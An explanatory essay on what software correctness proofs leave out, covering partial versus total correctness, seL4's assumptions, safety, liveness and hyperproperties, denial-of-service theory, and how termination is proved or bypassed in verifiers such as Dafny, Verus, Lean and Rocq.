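# Availability, liveness and resource exhaustion as gaps in software correctness proofs

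## What a correctness proof says and leaves unsaid

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers require. Verifiers first write a precise description of the required behaviour, called the specification, and then prove that the program meets it on every possible input, whereas testing tries only a sample. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, list operating-system kernels, web-encryption software, distributed systems and cryptographic code among the programs that now have such proofs.

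The usual goal of a correctness proof is functional correctness, which means that a program's behaviour always agrees with its specification. Specifications mostly describe results, but users also need the program to produce an answer, to do so while the answer is still useful, and not to crash for lack of memory. Security engineers call this availability, and a program whose results are proved correct can still have very little of it.

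### A theorem about a lookup service

Suppose a company runs a small key-value service that stores phone numbers under names. A client sends a name and gets a number back. The obvious theorem to prove is that any number returned is the one stored under that name.

Logicians write theorems of this kind as Hoare triples, {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of program, the precondition P describes the memory before C runs, and the postcondition Q describes it afterwards. If T is the table and T(k) the value it holds for key k, the triple for the service is:

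{the table is T and the requested key is k} lookup {the result is T(k)}

The textbook chapter *Hoare Logic, Part I* defines the triple {P} C {Q} to mean that if C begins in a state satisfying P and eventually terminates, then the final state satisfies Q. For example, {X = 2} X := X + 1 {X = 3} is valid, but {true} skip {false} is not, because skip terminates immediately and no state satisfies "false".

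Proving a triple means applying a small set of rules, roughly one for each construct of the programming language. A proof about a real program takes many thousands of steps, so people write it in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean that checks every step against the rules of logic. People can rely on a proof that is "machine-checked" in this way without following it themselves, but someone still has to read the theorem to know what was proved.

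### Partial and total correctness

The notation dates from Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which proves the correctness of a program that divides x by y using repeated subtraction on non-negative integers. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q.

The proof uses the invariant x = r + y·q, a statement that stays true however many times the loop runs. It holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0. Each pass replaces r by r − y and q by q + 1, which keeps it true because (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q. The loop stops only when its condition is false, which means r < y. This gives Hoare's theorem that, from any starting values, if the program ends, then x = r + y·q and the remainder r is smaller than y.

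If y is 0, subtracting it leaves r unchanged, so 0 ≤ r stays true and the program runs forever. The theorem doesn't exclude y = 0, but it is still true because, under the second "if" in the definition, a program that never reaches a final state cannot violate the postcondition.

Hoare acknowledged in the same paper that his rules give no basis for proving termination, and he asked readers to understand every triple as beginning "provided that the program successfully terminates". This reading is now called partial correctness, meaning that if the program finishes, its result is right.

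The extreme case is a loop that does nothing forever, "while true do skip". An older edition of *Hoare Logic, Part I* has a short proof that this loop satisfies every postcondition. The proof takes "true" as the invariant, which any loop body preserves. On exit the loop's condition must be false, but it is the constant "true", so the exit state is contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction. The lecture notes *Axiomatic Semantics and Hoare Logic* use this as a test for nontermination, since {true} C {false} is valid exactly when C does not terminate. Someone could therefore replace the whole body of the lookup service with this loop and prove the lookup theorem in a few lines.

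Total correctness is the stronger property that the program finishes and its result is right. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) extended Hoare's method so that one proof could establish both. Proving total correctness of the division program requires adding the missing precondition y > 0.

### Refinement

For a large system, people often prefer to compare the code with an abstract, easy-to-read description of the whole system. Refinement means that the abstract description allows every behaviour of the code.

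The standard way to prove that code refines an abstract description is forward simulation. One defines a relation between concrete and abstract states and shows that whenever the code takes a step from a related pair of states, the abstract description has a matching step that leads to a related pair again. Whole runs then match step by step. For the lookup service, the abstract state might be the function T and the concrete state a hash table spread over memory, with the relation "the hash table contains exactly the pairs in T". Once the simulation is proved, any Hoare triple that holds of the abstract description also holds of the code.

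But the comparison runs in only one direction. Each step the code takes must match a step the specification allows, but the code need not take every step the specification allows. A specification that leaves choices open can therefore permit more than its readers expect. The best-known refinement proof concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The paper *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) prints the abstract specification of the kernel's scheduler, the part that decides which thread (strand of running program) gets the processor next. The specification lets the scheduler pick any runnable thread or the idle thread, which does no work. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy this specification, even though no application would ever run. In seL4, a more detailed layer beneath rules this out, because it fixes a particular scheduling order and the C code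 must refine it too.

### Three services that meet the theorem and fail their users

Go back to the lookup service and its triple, and consider three versions that a programmer might ship.

The endless version accepts a request and goes into a loop. It never returns a wrong value because it never returns one.

The slow version searches the table so inefficiently that it takes a year to return the correct answer. It also satisfies total correctness, because it finishes in finite time.

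The crashing version answers at once, but it keeps a record of every request in memory and never discards any. At a kilobyte per record, a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 16 million records. Then an allocation fails and the process aborts, although every answer it gave was right. Whether it satisfies total correctness depends on the proof's model of the machine. It does if the model has unlimited memory, as many do because that makes the proofs simpler.

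Hoare anticipated most of this in his 1969 paper, which lists endless loops, the size of storage and an operating system's time limit as reasons a program may fail to terminate. He advised proving that there are no endless loops, and otherwise proving the conditional theorem and relying on the implementation to give a warning when it had to abandon a program. That was sensible for a batch job at the time, since an operator could read the warning and run the job again, but it works less well for a service used by strangers.

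Security terms cover what the triple leaves out. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines availability as being usable on demand by an authorised user "according to performance specifications for the system", so nobody can judge availability without a figure for how fast is fast enough. Denial of service is an attack that takes availability away. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in *denial of service (DoS)* to include "the delaying of time-critical operations", where time-critical may mean milliseconds or hours depending on the service. The OPC Foundation, which maintains a communication standard for industrial equipment, lists message flooding, resource exhaustion and application crashes as ways to cause it. Resource exhaustion means using up a finite resource, such as processor time, memory, connections or bandwidth, until no more work can be done.

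| Version | Right if it answers? | Finishes? | How it fails its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless | Yes | No | No service at all; each request also ties up a processor |
| Slow | Yes | Yes | The delay makes the service useless |
| Crashing | Yes | Only while memory lasts | Resource exhaustion, then a crash |

All of these can happen without an attacker, as ordinary outages. The crashing version is the easiest to turn into denial of service, because a hostile client only has to send valid requests until the memory is full, and the service then fails for everyone else too.

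### seL4 and the trusted computing base

The standard example of a theorem stronger than the lookup theorem is the one proved for the seL4 microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can bring down everything above it. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and moves the rest, including device drivers, into ordinary programs. Klein and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that the 8,700 lines of C that then made up seL4 refine a detailed executable specification, and that this specification refines an abstract one. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the others mostly spent on tools and methods.

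Their model lets user programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The theorem also goes beyond partial correctness. As long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and every call to it terminates. In *It's Time for Trustworthy Systems*, Heiser, Murray and Klein treat termination, timeliness and availability as properties distinct from functional correctness, and they report a separate analysis of the kernel's worst-case timing.

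The seL4 project's overview of its proofs reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years. The developers have also proved further properties for some configurations, including one called availability, which means that an application cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources. This is narrower than what users mean by availability, since it would protect the lookup service running on seL4 from other applications but not from its own loop.

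Every such theorem rests on a trusted computing base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct without proving it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the management of the processor's caches. The hardware must work as the model predicts, and devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. One argument about how the kernel sees its own memory is partly informal, and the developers admit to "potential for human error" there. On some architectures, an automatic check of the compiler's output has removed the compiler from the list. The proof of confidentiality also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information could leak, which the developers know is untrue of timing.

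The project reports that its developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code (hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and start-up code), even in verified configurations.

Several gaps in the proof directly affect availability. On some architectures, a driver that writes to a read-only hardware register can halt the whole machine, so the developers require such drivers to be verified themselves or to have a verified wrapper. The proof doesn't model the timer that interrupts running programs. Klein and colleagues proved only that the kernel behaves correctly on each tick, so if the ticks stopped, one program could keep the processor indefinitely without contradicting that result. A user-level program outside the kernel decides who gets how much memory, and they point out that this program still belongs to the trusted base.

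Murray and van Oorschot explain why further proof cannot remove every assumption. A proof is a deduction about a formal model, and whether a physical machine matches the model is an empirical question. Their example is the row-hammer attack, in which a program changes memory cells that it never writes to. The attack violates the premise that a cell changes only when something writes to it, but it does not refute any theorem. They think these assumptions get too little attention. In February 2018 they counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free", claims that its developers carefully avoid making.

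The proof checker is also in the trusted base. Heiser and colleagues called mistakes in a machine-checked proof "a nonissue in practice", and this still seems fair for a team trying to get its own proof right. It holds less well when the proof comes from a stranger. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that a certain simple loop on whole numbers always reaches 1. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that both Lean's own core and an independent checker accepted it. According to Lean (2026), the forgery exploited a different flaw in each. By September Lean had fixed three more such faults, found by adversarial testing with AI.

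The specification needs a different kind of trust. Klein and colleagues agree with the cynic that an implementation proof shows the code has exactly the same bugs as its specification. Specifications can also be hard to read. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to teach it. The lookup theorem takes only a minute to understand, and it still permits all three bad services. Larger programs fail in the same two places. For example, the compression program lean-zip has a proof that decompression undoes compression, but kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory crash in a part that no theorem covered and an overflow in the runtime underneath.

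A proof can exclude an availability failure only if the failure can happen in the model. To rule out a program that runs forever, the theorem has to include termination. Ruling out slow responses requires a clock in the model and a deadline in the specification, and ruling out crashes from memory exhaustion requires a model with finite memory. Each addition makes the proof harder and ties it more closely to a particular machine. Even then, a flood of valid requests may exceed what any program on that machine could serve, and no proof about the program can prevent that.

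## Safety, liveness and deadlines as different kinds of property

A Hoare triple relates only the start and end of a run. This works well for a division program but poorly for the lookup service, which should run for months without finishing and whose users care about what happens along the way. To state requirements about what happens during a run, verifiers reason about the whole run.

### Runs as traces, requirements as sets

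A trace is the sequence of states, possibly infinite, that a system passes through in one run. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat every trace as infinite by repeating the last state forever if a run stops. A property is the set of traces that a requirement permits, and a program has the property if every trace it can produce is in that set.

In this form the lookup theorem is the set of all traces in which the program never outputs a wrong number. Every trace of the version that runs forever belongs to that set.

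The distinction between safety and liveness goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which is about programs made of several processes that run at once. Lamport wrote that a safety property "states that something will not happen" and a liveness property "states that something must happen". His examples are partial correctness for safety and termination for liveness.

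In Lamport's first worked proof, a producer process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer process takes them out. He proves that the number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, so the producer never overfills the buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. The theorem also holds for runs in which the same process gets every turn. In one such run, the producer fills the buffer and then checks for ever whether there is room, while the consumer never reads anything. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any message is ever read. Lamport notes that a proof of liveness has to exclude such runs, which requires a fairness assumption that a step which stays possible eventually happens.

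### The exact definitions

Alpern and Schneider replaced the vague phrases "something bad" and "something good" with conditions on sets of traces. Here σ is an infinite trace, σᵢ is its first i states, α is any finite run, and αβ is α followed by β.

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some i such that no continuation β puts σᵢβ in P.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite run α, there is some continuation β that puts αβ in P.

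A violation of a safety property occurs at a finite point in an execution, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. No finite execution can violate a liveness property, because every finite execution can be extended to one that satisfies it. The good thing that a liveness property requires need not be a single event. Starvation freedom, for instance, requires a process to make progress infinitely often.

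Only the set of all traces, which excludes nothing, is both a safety and a liveness property. If a safety property excludes a trace, some finite beginning of that trace has no permitted continuation, so it can't be a liveness property, which permits some continuation of every finite beginning.

### Why every property splits in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Total correctness is one example, because a program can violate it by stopping with a wrong result, which is visible when it stops, or by running forever, which can't be confirmed by watching it for any finite time. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For total correctness, these are partial correctness and termination.

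To prove this, take any property P and let S be the set of traces whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. S contains P. It is also a safety property, because a trace outside S has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, so every other trace with that beginning is also outside S. S may be larger than P, since it includes traces that never satisfy P even though each of their finite beginnings could be continued in a way that does. If P is "the program terminates", S is the set of all traces.

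Let L be the set of all traces except those in S but not in P. A trace in both S and L must be in P, because L excludes every trace in S that is not in P. To show that L is a liveness property, take any finite run α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L, because L contains P. If α has no continuation in P, then every continuation of α lies outside S, and L contains everything outside S. Either way, α has a continuation in L.

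Distinguishing safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. A safety proof needs an invariant, such as x = r + y·q in Hoare's division program, while a liveness proof needs a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so forever.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties if the system has at least two states, a and b. Their proof uses the requirements "from some point on the system stays in a" and "from some point on it stays in b". Each is a liveness property because any finite run can be continued so as to meet it, but no run meets both. A specification can therefore be impossible to satisfy even though each of its liveness requirements, taken alone, looks achievable at every moment.

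### Four requirements on a service

"The service never crashes" is a safety property if the model has a state that represents a crash. A restart may bring the service back, but the trace still contains the crash. Alpern and Schneider also classify freedom from deadlock (processes blocked because each waits for another) as a safety property.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call the property that every request is eventually answered guaranteed service. Formally, if a request arrives at position i of the trace, the system must complete its response at some later position j. This is a liveness property because any finite run, however many requests are waiting, can be extended to one that answers them all.

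"Every request is answered within 100 milliseconds" is a safety property, although it resembles the previous example. Suppose the states include a clock, and the clock shows that 101 milliseconds have passed since a request that is still unanswered. No later answer can make that trace acceptable. Alpern and Schneider point out that a safety property can never require something to happen "sometime". This requirement is consistent with that, because it only forbids states in which a request has been open for more than 100 milliseconds. The service can avoid those states only by answering.

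That reasoning assumes the clock keeps moving. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues build this assumption into their model by allowing only infinite traces with infinitely many clock ticks, and the finite prefixes of those traces. Otherwise, a trace in which the program takes endless steps while the clock stands still would meet any deadline. As long as the clock keeps moving, a response within 100 milliseconds implies an eventual response, so bounded response is strictly stronger than eventual response.

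"This program terminates" is a liveness property, because a run that has not stopped yet could still stop at the next step. The classification considers all conceivable sequences of states, not just those a particular program can produce, so termination is a liveness property even for the loop "while true do skip", which provably never stops. "This program terminates within a million steps" is a safety property, because a run that reaches step 1,000,001 has violated it.

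### What each kind is worth to someone waiting

A system that does nothing satisfies many safety specifications, because a safety property only rules out traces and a program rarely violates one by doing less. Schneider gives an example from electronic commerce in *Enforceable Security Policies*. Once a customer has paid, the seller may take no action other than to deliver the service. A seller that takes the money and then does nothing more complies with this rule. Schneider explains that customers actually want payment to guarantee service, which is not a safety property because no finite run proves that the service will never come.

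Once a clock is added, even a server that does nothing can violate a safety property, because it breaks the 100-millisecond requirement shortly after its first request.

A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something eventually happens but sets no deadline. Suppose a vendor proves that the lookup service eventually answers every request, and a customer has been waiting for a year. The wait is not evidence against the theorem, and no finite log or test could be. The slow version of the service satisfies the theorem. The theorem also doesn't help a programmer whose code calls the service decide how long to wait before giving up.

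Bounded response sets a numerical limit on response time, and a simple monitor can check whether a system meets it. Henzinger's *The Quest for Average Response Time* sketches one for a limit of three clock ticks. The monitor sets a counter to 0 when a request arrives, adds 1 at every tick, and reports an error if the counter passes 3 before an answer arrives.

Reporting a missed deadline is much easier than preventing one. Schneider studied mechanisms, such as firewalls and security kernels, that watch a program run and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. His main example of a safety property they cannot enforce is a real-time deadline, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the limit is a number of execution steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the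 last permitted step, but the user then gets no result.

Basin and colleagues proved this. Suppose a delivery must follow each request within three ticks. Three ticks after a request, the monitor has to let the run continue, because the delivery could still arrive in time. If it doesn't arrive, the monitor cannot stop the fourth tick from breaking the rule. Other researchers have studied stronger mechanisms that can insert actions, but such a mechanism would have to produce the right answer itself. In general, then, guaranteeing a deadline requires proving a bound on the code's running time before the program runs.

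### Averages belong to the whole system

Service contracts often promise an average where a user might prefer a deadline. Clarkson and Schneider list the usual measures as mean response time, the percentage of requests served within a set time, and percentage uptime. A set of traces can express a deadline, but not a promise that the mean response time over all of a system's runs is at most one second.

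Suppose a system has only two possible runs, each with one request. The request is answered in 0.2 seconds in run A and 1.5 seconds in run B. The mean is 0.85 seconds, so the system keeps the promise. If the promise were a set of permitted traces, B would have to be in the set. But then a system whose only run is B would also keep the promise, even though its mean is 1.5 seconds. Whether B is acceptable therefore depends on the system's other runs.

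Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this type a hyperproperty, a set of sets of traces, which amounts to a set of permitted systems. Every ordinary property P corresponds to a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P. Removing some of a system's possible runs can never violate an ordinary property, so a refinement proof like seL4's can carry such properties from an abstract description down to the code. But removing runs can violate a requirement on an average, as happens when the two-run system loses run A. A team could therefore prove that its design has a good mean response time and that its code refines the design, and the code could still have a bad mean.

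A limit on mean response time over all runs also has the weakness of liveness. No finite set of measurements can establish a violation, because adding a run with many quick answers could bring the mean back under the limit. Clarkson and Schneider call this hyperliveness, and they note that a limit on maximum response time is a safety property.

A system usually has infinitely many runs, and Clarkson and Schneider leave open how to define the mean of an infinite set of response times. In practice someone has to estimate how likely each run is, and an attacker can make any such estimate wrong by choosing the requests. A client that sends only the request leading to run B waits 1.5 seconds every time, and the contract still holds.

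The wording of the contract affects which kind of property it states. "The mean response time within each run is below one second" is an ordinary property of single traces. A promise about each calendar month is better still, because the figure is final when the month ends, which makes it a safety property. For example, an uptime of 99.9 per cent over a 30-day month allows about 43 minutes of outage, and a 44th minute breaks the promise permanently.

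### Denial of service as a waiting time

Research on denial of service started with multi-user operating systems and reached a similar choice between "eventually" and "by a certain time". Virgil Gligor's one-page *A Note on the Denial-of-Service Problem* (1983) defined the problem in general terms and argued that no existing protection mechanism or model demonstrably resolved it. Gligor traced all its instances to a common cause, which he called interuser dependency.

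*A Formal Specification and Verification Method for the Prevention of Denial of Service* (Yu and Gligor, 1988), a report on services written in the programming language Ada, gave the fuller theory. Yu and Gligor complained that few security practitioners even regarded denial of service as a security problem. By their definition, one group of authorised users denies service to another by making the service unavailable for longer than the intended and advertised waiting time. Denial of service is therefore possible only if the advertised time is finite and greater than zero, since a service with a waiting time of zero is in effect private, and with an infinite waiting time users have been promised nothing.

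In their sense, one user depends on another if the first can operate correctly only when the second does. Some dependencies are legitimate, as when two people choose to edit the same file. Others arise between people who have not chosen to share anything. For example, if one process uses up a resource inside a service, every other user of the service has to wait until that process gives some of it back.

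Yu and Gligor distinguish a finite waiting time, which guarantees that any user who asks will eventually get the service, from a maximum waiting time, which guarantees it within a stated number of time units. The first guarantee is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. They note that with a maximum, a user can set a timer to the maximum waiting time plus the maximum service time and know that something is wrong when it runs out. Real-time systems usually stated a maximum, but most time-sharing systems implicitly promised only a finite wait, and Yu and Gligor used the finite version in their proofs.

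### Why the other users had to be in the specification

Yu and Gligor's main example is a resource allocator with a pool of units that users acquire and release, where each user has a quota. They wanted to prove that every request to acquire units eventually succeeds, and found that a fair allocator was not enough.

Suppose the pool has ten units and two users each have a quota of ten. Each holds five and asks for five more. Neither has exceeded the quota and the allocator treats them equally, but no unit ever comes free because the allocator has no operation for taking units back, so both wait forever. A single user can also leave others waiting forever by acquiring many units and keeping them, or by getting stuck in some other service while holding them.

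The proof therefore needs a premise about behaviour outside the service, which Yu and Gligor call a user agreement. For the allocator, it requires that while a request is waiting, other users keep releasing units until enough are free. The allocator itself must follow two policies. The simultaneity policy ensures that released units accumulate until a large request can succeed, because small requests might otherwise take each unit as it became free. It also ensures that the units are free at a moment when the allocator is not busy with another operation. The fairness policy ensures that a request that repeatedly gets such opportunities eventually completes.

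Now suppose, for contradiction, that a request waits for ever. By the user agreement and the simultaneity policy, enough units are free infinitely often. The allocator is also idle infinitely often, because every operation on it finishes. By simultaneity, both conditions hold at the same moment infinitely often. By fairness, the request then completes, which is a contradiction.

Yu and Gligor put the agreement outside the service's specification because a service cannot predict what its users will do between calls, and because some agreements span several services. An old rule against deadlock, for example, has all users acquire resources in one fixed order. They did not expect users to keep such agreements voluntarily, and suggested that code placed in front of the service could enforce them. In their Ada version, a separate task makes each call on the user's behalf, so no units are lost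 if the user's program dies during the call. But if the program dies between acquiring and releasing units, the service cannot detect this, and the surrounding system has to clean up. The journal version, *A specification and verification method for preventing denial of service* (Yu and Gligor, 1990), limits the method to cases without failures or integrity violations.

The report also contains an allocator with a maximum waiting time. It counts a request's repeated attempts, and when the count reaches the limit, it serves nobody else until enough units have been returned. This limits how often other users can overtake the request but, despite the name, not how long the request waits. If the holders never release their units, the allocator and all other users wait forever.

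Millen's *A resource allocation model for denial of service* (1992) extended the idea with a resource monitor that supports a waiting-time policy for "benign processes". It also suggested probabilistic policies alongside the finite and maximum ones. A guarantee that most requests are served within a certain time is another hyperproperty in the sense of Clarkson and Schneider, who put a similar probabilistic deadline in the same class as mean response time.

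### Whether availability is simply liveness

It is natural to think of availability as the liveness part of security. Schneider argues that if availability means nobody is denied a resource forever, it cannot be a safety property, because any finite run can still go on to grant the resource. There are also practical reasons to treat it this way. A liveness proof does not depend on the speed of the machine, so it still holds if the hardware changes. A system that never answers also misses every deadline, so it is sensible to check liveness early. Where nobody can bound a delay, as with messages crossing the public internet, it may only be possible to prove that an answer eventually arrives.

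Still, nearly all the definitions that security engineers use involve a time. Shirey's refers to performance specifications, NIST's to delays in time-critical operations, and Gligor's to an advertised waiting time. Once someone specifies the time limit, the requirement is a safety property, as Schneider says of Gligor's version. Yu and Gligor treated some denials of service as liveness problems, such as making another user wait indefinitely, and others as safety problems, such as a permanent deadlock or disabling the service so that it gives others incorrect results.

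Availability seems to require a deadline, at least for any service whose users cannot wait indefinitely. Liveness guarantees only that a response will come eventually, which may be all a service can promise if nobody can commit to a time limit. Proving that a service meets a deadline, like proving liveness, requires an assumption about how other users behave. Yu and Gligor had in mind people with accounts on a shared machine, where the operating system could check or constrain their programs, but a public lookup service can rely only on the limits its own code can enforce on clients.

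## Proving that a program terminates

Termination is the liveness half of total correctness. The usual way to prove it is to find a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. A formula that computes such a quantity from the program's variables is called a ranking function. Diffblue, which makes checking tools for C, credits the method to Robert Floyd's paper *Assigning Meaning to Programs*.

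### Orders without endless descent

An order is well-founded if it has no infinite sequence of values that keeps getting smaller. The whole numbers from 0 upwards are well-founded, because a decreasing sequence that starts at n can have at most n more members. The positive fractions are not well-founded, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... never ends. A program that halves an exact positive fraction until it reaches 0 would therefore run forever, even though the fraction gets smaller on every pass.

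Take a loop with condition b, body C and invariant I. A whole-number expression E is a ranking function for the loop if two things hold:

- Whenever I and b are true, E ≥ 0.
- For every number v, {I and b and E = v} C {E < v}.

The loop body must also terminate, so any loop inside it needs its own termination proof. Each pass starts with E at 0 or above and lowers it by at least 1, so a loop that starts with E = k makes at most k + 1 passes.

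Suppose the lookup service finds names in a sorted list by binary search, with the variables low and high marking the part it has not yet searched. The Viper project, which develops the Gobra verifier for Go, uses this search as an example. The difference high − low falls on every pass. The variable high alone is not a ranking function, because some passes change only low.

### Euclid's algorithm

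Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers m and n. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* course notes set a version of it as a termination exercise. The program starts with x = m and y = n. While x and y differ, it subtracts the smaller from the larger. When they are equal, their value is the answer.

The invariant is that x and y are both positive. It holds at the start because m and n are positive. If x < y, the program replaces y by y − x, which is still positive, and leaves x alone. If x > y, the same argument works with the two variables swapped.

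The ranking function is x + y. By the invariant it is at least 2, so it is never negative. If x < y, the new sum is x + (y − x) = y, so the sum falls by x, which is at least 1. Otherwise it falls by y, which is also at least 1. The loop therefore stops. Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs are (48, 18), (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6), and the sums are 66, 48, 30, 18 and 12.

The proof depends on the precondition, because if n is 0, the program subtracts 0 from x forever, as Hoare's division program does with a divisor of 0.

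### When one number is not enough

Some loops stop even though no simple formula decreases in value on every pass. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a loop that runs while x > 0, replaces x by x − y and then adds 1 to y. If y starts negative, x grows at first. Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0.

No linear formula ax + by + c is a ranking function for this loop. Each pass lowers its value by ay − b. If a is not 0, some value of y makes ay − b negative, so the formula's value rises. If a is 0, the formula depends only on y and falls only if b < 0. It then drops below 0 for large y, while x can still be positive.

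A pair of numbers in lexicographic order can prove that this loop terminates. This order compares the first numbers of two pairs, and compares the second only if the first are equal. It is well-founded on pairs of non-negative integers. For this loop, the first number is 1 − y while y ≤ 0 and 0 afterwards, and the second is x. While y ≤ 0, the first number decreases, so x can change in any way. Once y is positive, the first number stays at 0 and x decreases.

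This argument treats integers as unlimited. Li and colleagues rely on a separate check for overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the space the machine allots it.

### Collatz

The Collatz conjecture, the subject of the forged Lean proof, concerns a loop that is just as short. While n is greater than 1, the loop halves n if n is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if n is odd. Starting from 6, n goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The value of n is not a ranking function, because it rises after every odd number. Starting from 27, n climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1.

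Li and colleagues note that every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function. If the conjecture is true, the number of steps left before n reaches 1 is a ranking function for this loop. But to use it, someone would first have to show that this number is finite for every n, which is the conjecture itself. *Termination*, a tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, calls the conjecture an open problem and gives this loop as an example whose termination the verifier can't be expected to prove.

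### What the halting problem rules out

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. If such an algorithm, H, existed, a program D could take the text of any program and use H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text. D could then loop for ever if H outputs "halts" and stop if H outputs "runs for ever". Given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H outputs, so H cannot exist.

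The undecidability of the halting problem rules out a single method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it terminates. People can still prove that a particular program terminates, as the proof for Euclid's algorithm shows. Automatic tools can also handle many programs if they may sometimes answer "unknown". But any checker that accepts only terminating programs must also reject some terminating programs.

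Termination is undecidable, and by Rice's theorem so is every other non-trivial property of what programs do, including memory safety (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). Verifiers therefore rely on people, or now language models, to supply the difficult parts of the proof.

### Where verifiers let termination go

Dafny checks termination by default. The programmer writes a ranking function in a `decreases` clause, or leaves it out if Dafny's guess is good enough. For a loop with a condition of the form A < B, Dafny guesses B − A.

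In Dafny, `decreases *` turns off the termination check, so a theorem about a method that uses it gives only partial correctness. Dafny's *Specifications* permits it on loops and compiled methods but not on lemmas or mathematical functions. A method must be marked `decreases *` if any loop it contains or method it calls is marked that way. A reader can therefore tell whether termination was proved from the outermost method's declaration alone, provided that the proof contains no unproved axioms or `assume` statements.

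A server can legitimately use the star, because its main loop should run forever. The reader should look for a separate theorem about the lookup service's method for handling one request, and that method should have no star.

Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, requires functions used in specifications to terminate. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* explains that a definition such as bogus(n) = bogus(n) + 1 would otherwise make it possible to prove that 0 = 1. Executable functions may run for ever. By default their loops still need a `decreases` clause, but the check assumes that every function they call terminates. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes it as "a lint, not a complete guarantee of termination". The attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` turns the check off for a function, a module or a whole package, so a reader has to look for it in the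 function and in everything it calls. In Gobra, searching for the word "decreases" is not enough, because `decreases _` makes termination an assumption.

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) go further and require functions to be total, meaning that they return a result on every input. Proofs in these systems are programs, so if a function could call itself forever, it could be used to prove any statement, including a false one. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* describes two main ways to justify recursion. Either each call works on a strictly smaller part of its input, or some measure decreases in a well-founded order with each call. A theorem about an ordinary Lean function need not mention termination, because Lean has already checked it.

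A function marked `partial` needs no termination proof, but Lean's proof-checking core then has no information about it except the type of its result. Unlike with Dafny's star, callers do not need the mark. A participant on Lean Zulip (2024), the community's discussion forum, explained that an ordinary function can therefore fail to terminate because it calls a partial one, and that nobody can show this inside the logic. For example, suppose f(x) returns 5 if the partial function g(x) gives 0, and 6 otherwise. Lean can prove that f always returns 5 or 6, but the compiled program hangs whenever g does. To find such cases, the reader has to check whether a function calls a partial one, directly or through other functions.

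Marking a function `partial_fixpoint` also removes the need for a termination proof, but still allows people to reason about the function. According to Lean's *Partial Fixpoint Recursion*, the logic treats a function that returns either "some value" or "none" as returning "none" on any input where it would run forever, though the compiled program keeps running. The resulting theorems have the form "if the lookup returns some v, then v is the stored number", which is again partial correctness.

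Rocq requires recursive calls to be on smaller parts of the input, and its guard checker enforces this rule. *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) shows that the attribute `bypass_check(guard)` lets through a one-line function that calls itself with the same argument and counts as a proof of falsehood. A change by SimonBoulier (2019), *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)*, added a command to switch the checker off and another to display the setting. It also made the output of `Print Assumptions`, which lists what a theorem depends on, clearer. Running `Print Assumptions` on the theorem is safer than searching the source by eye for bypassed checks.

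### Fuel

Programmers can also satisfy a termination checker by giving a function an extra number, called fuel, that falls by 1 at each recursive call. When it reaches 0, the function returns an "out of fuel" error. Any program becomes total this way. (Verus uses the word for something else, connected with how its prover handles recursive definitions.)

The theorem then usually covers only runs that return a proper result, so a lookup function that always reports "out of fuel" would satisfy it. Such a function is better for a server than one that loops forever, because it frees the processor, but the client still gets no number. The reader should look for a second theorem proving that a stated amount of fuel is always enough, and check that the running program supplies that amount.

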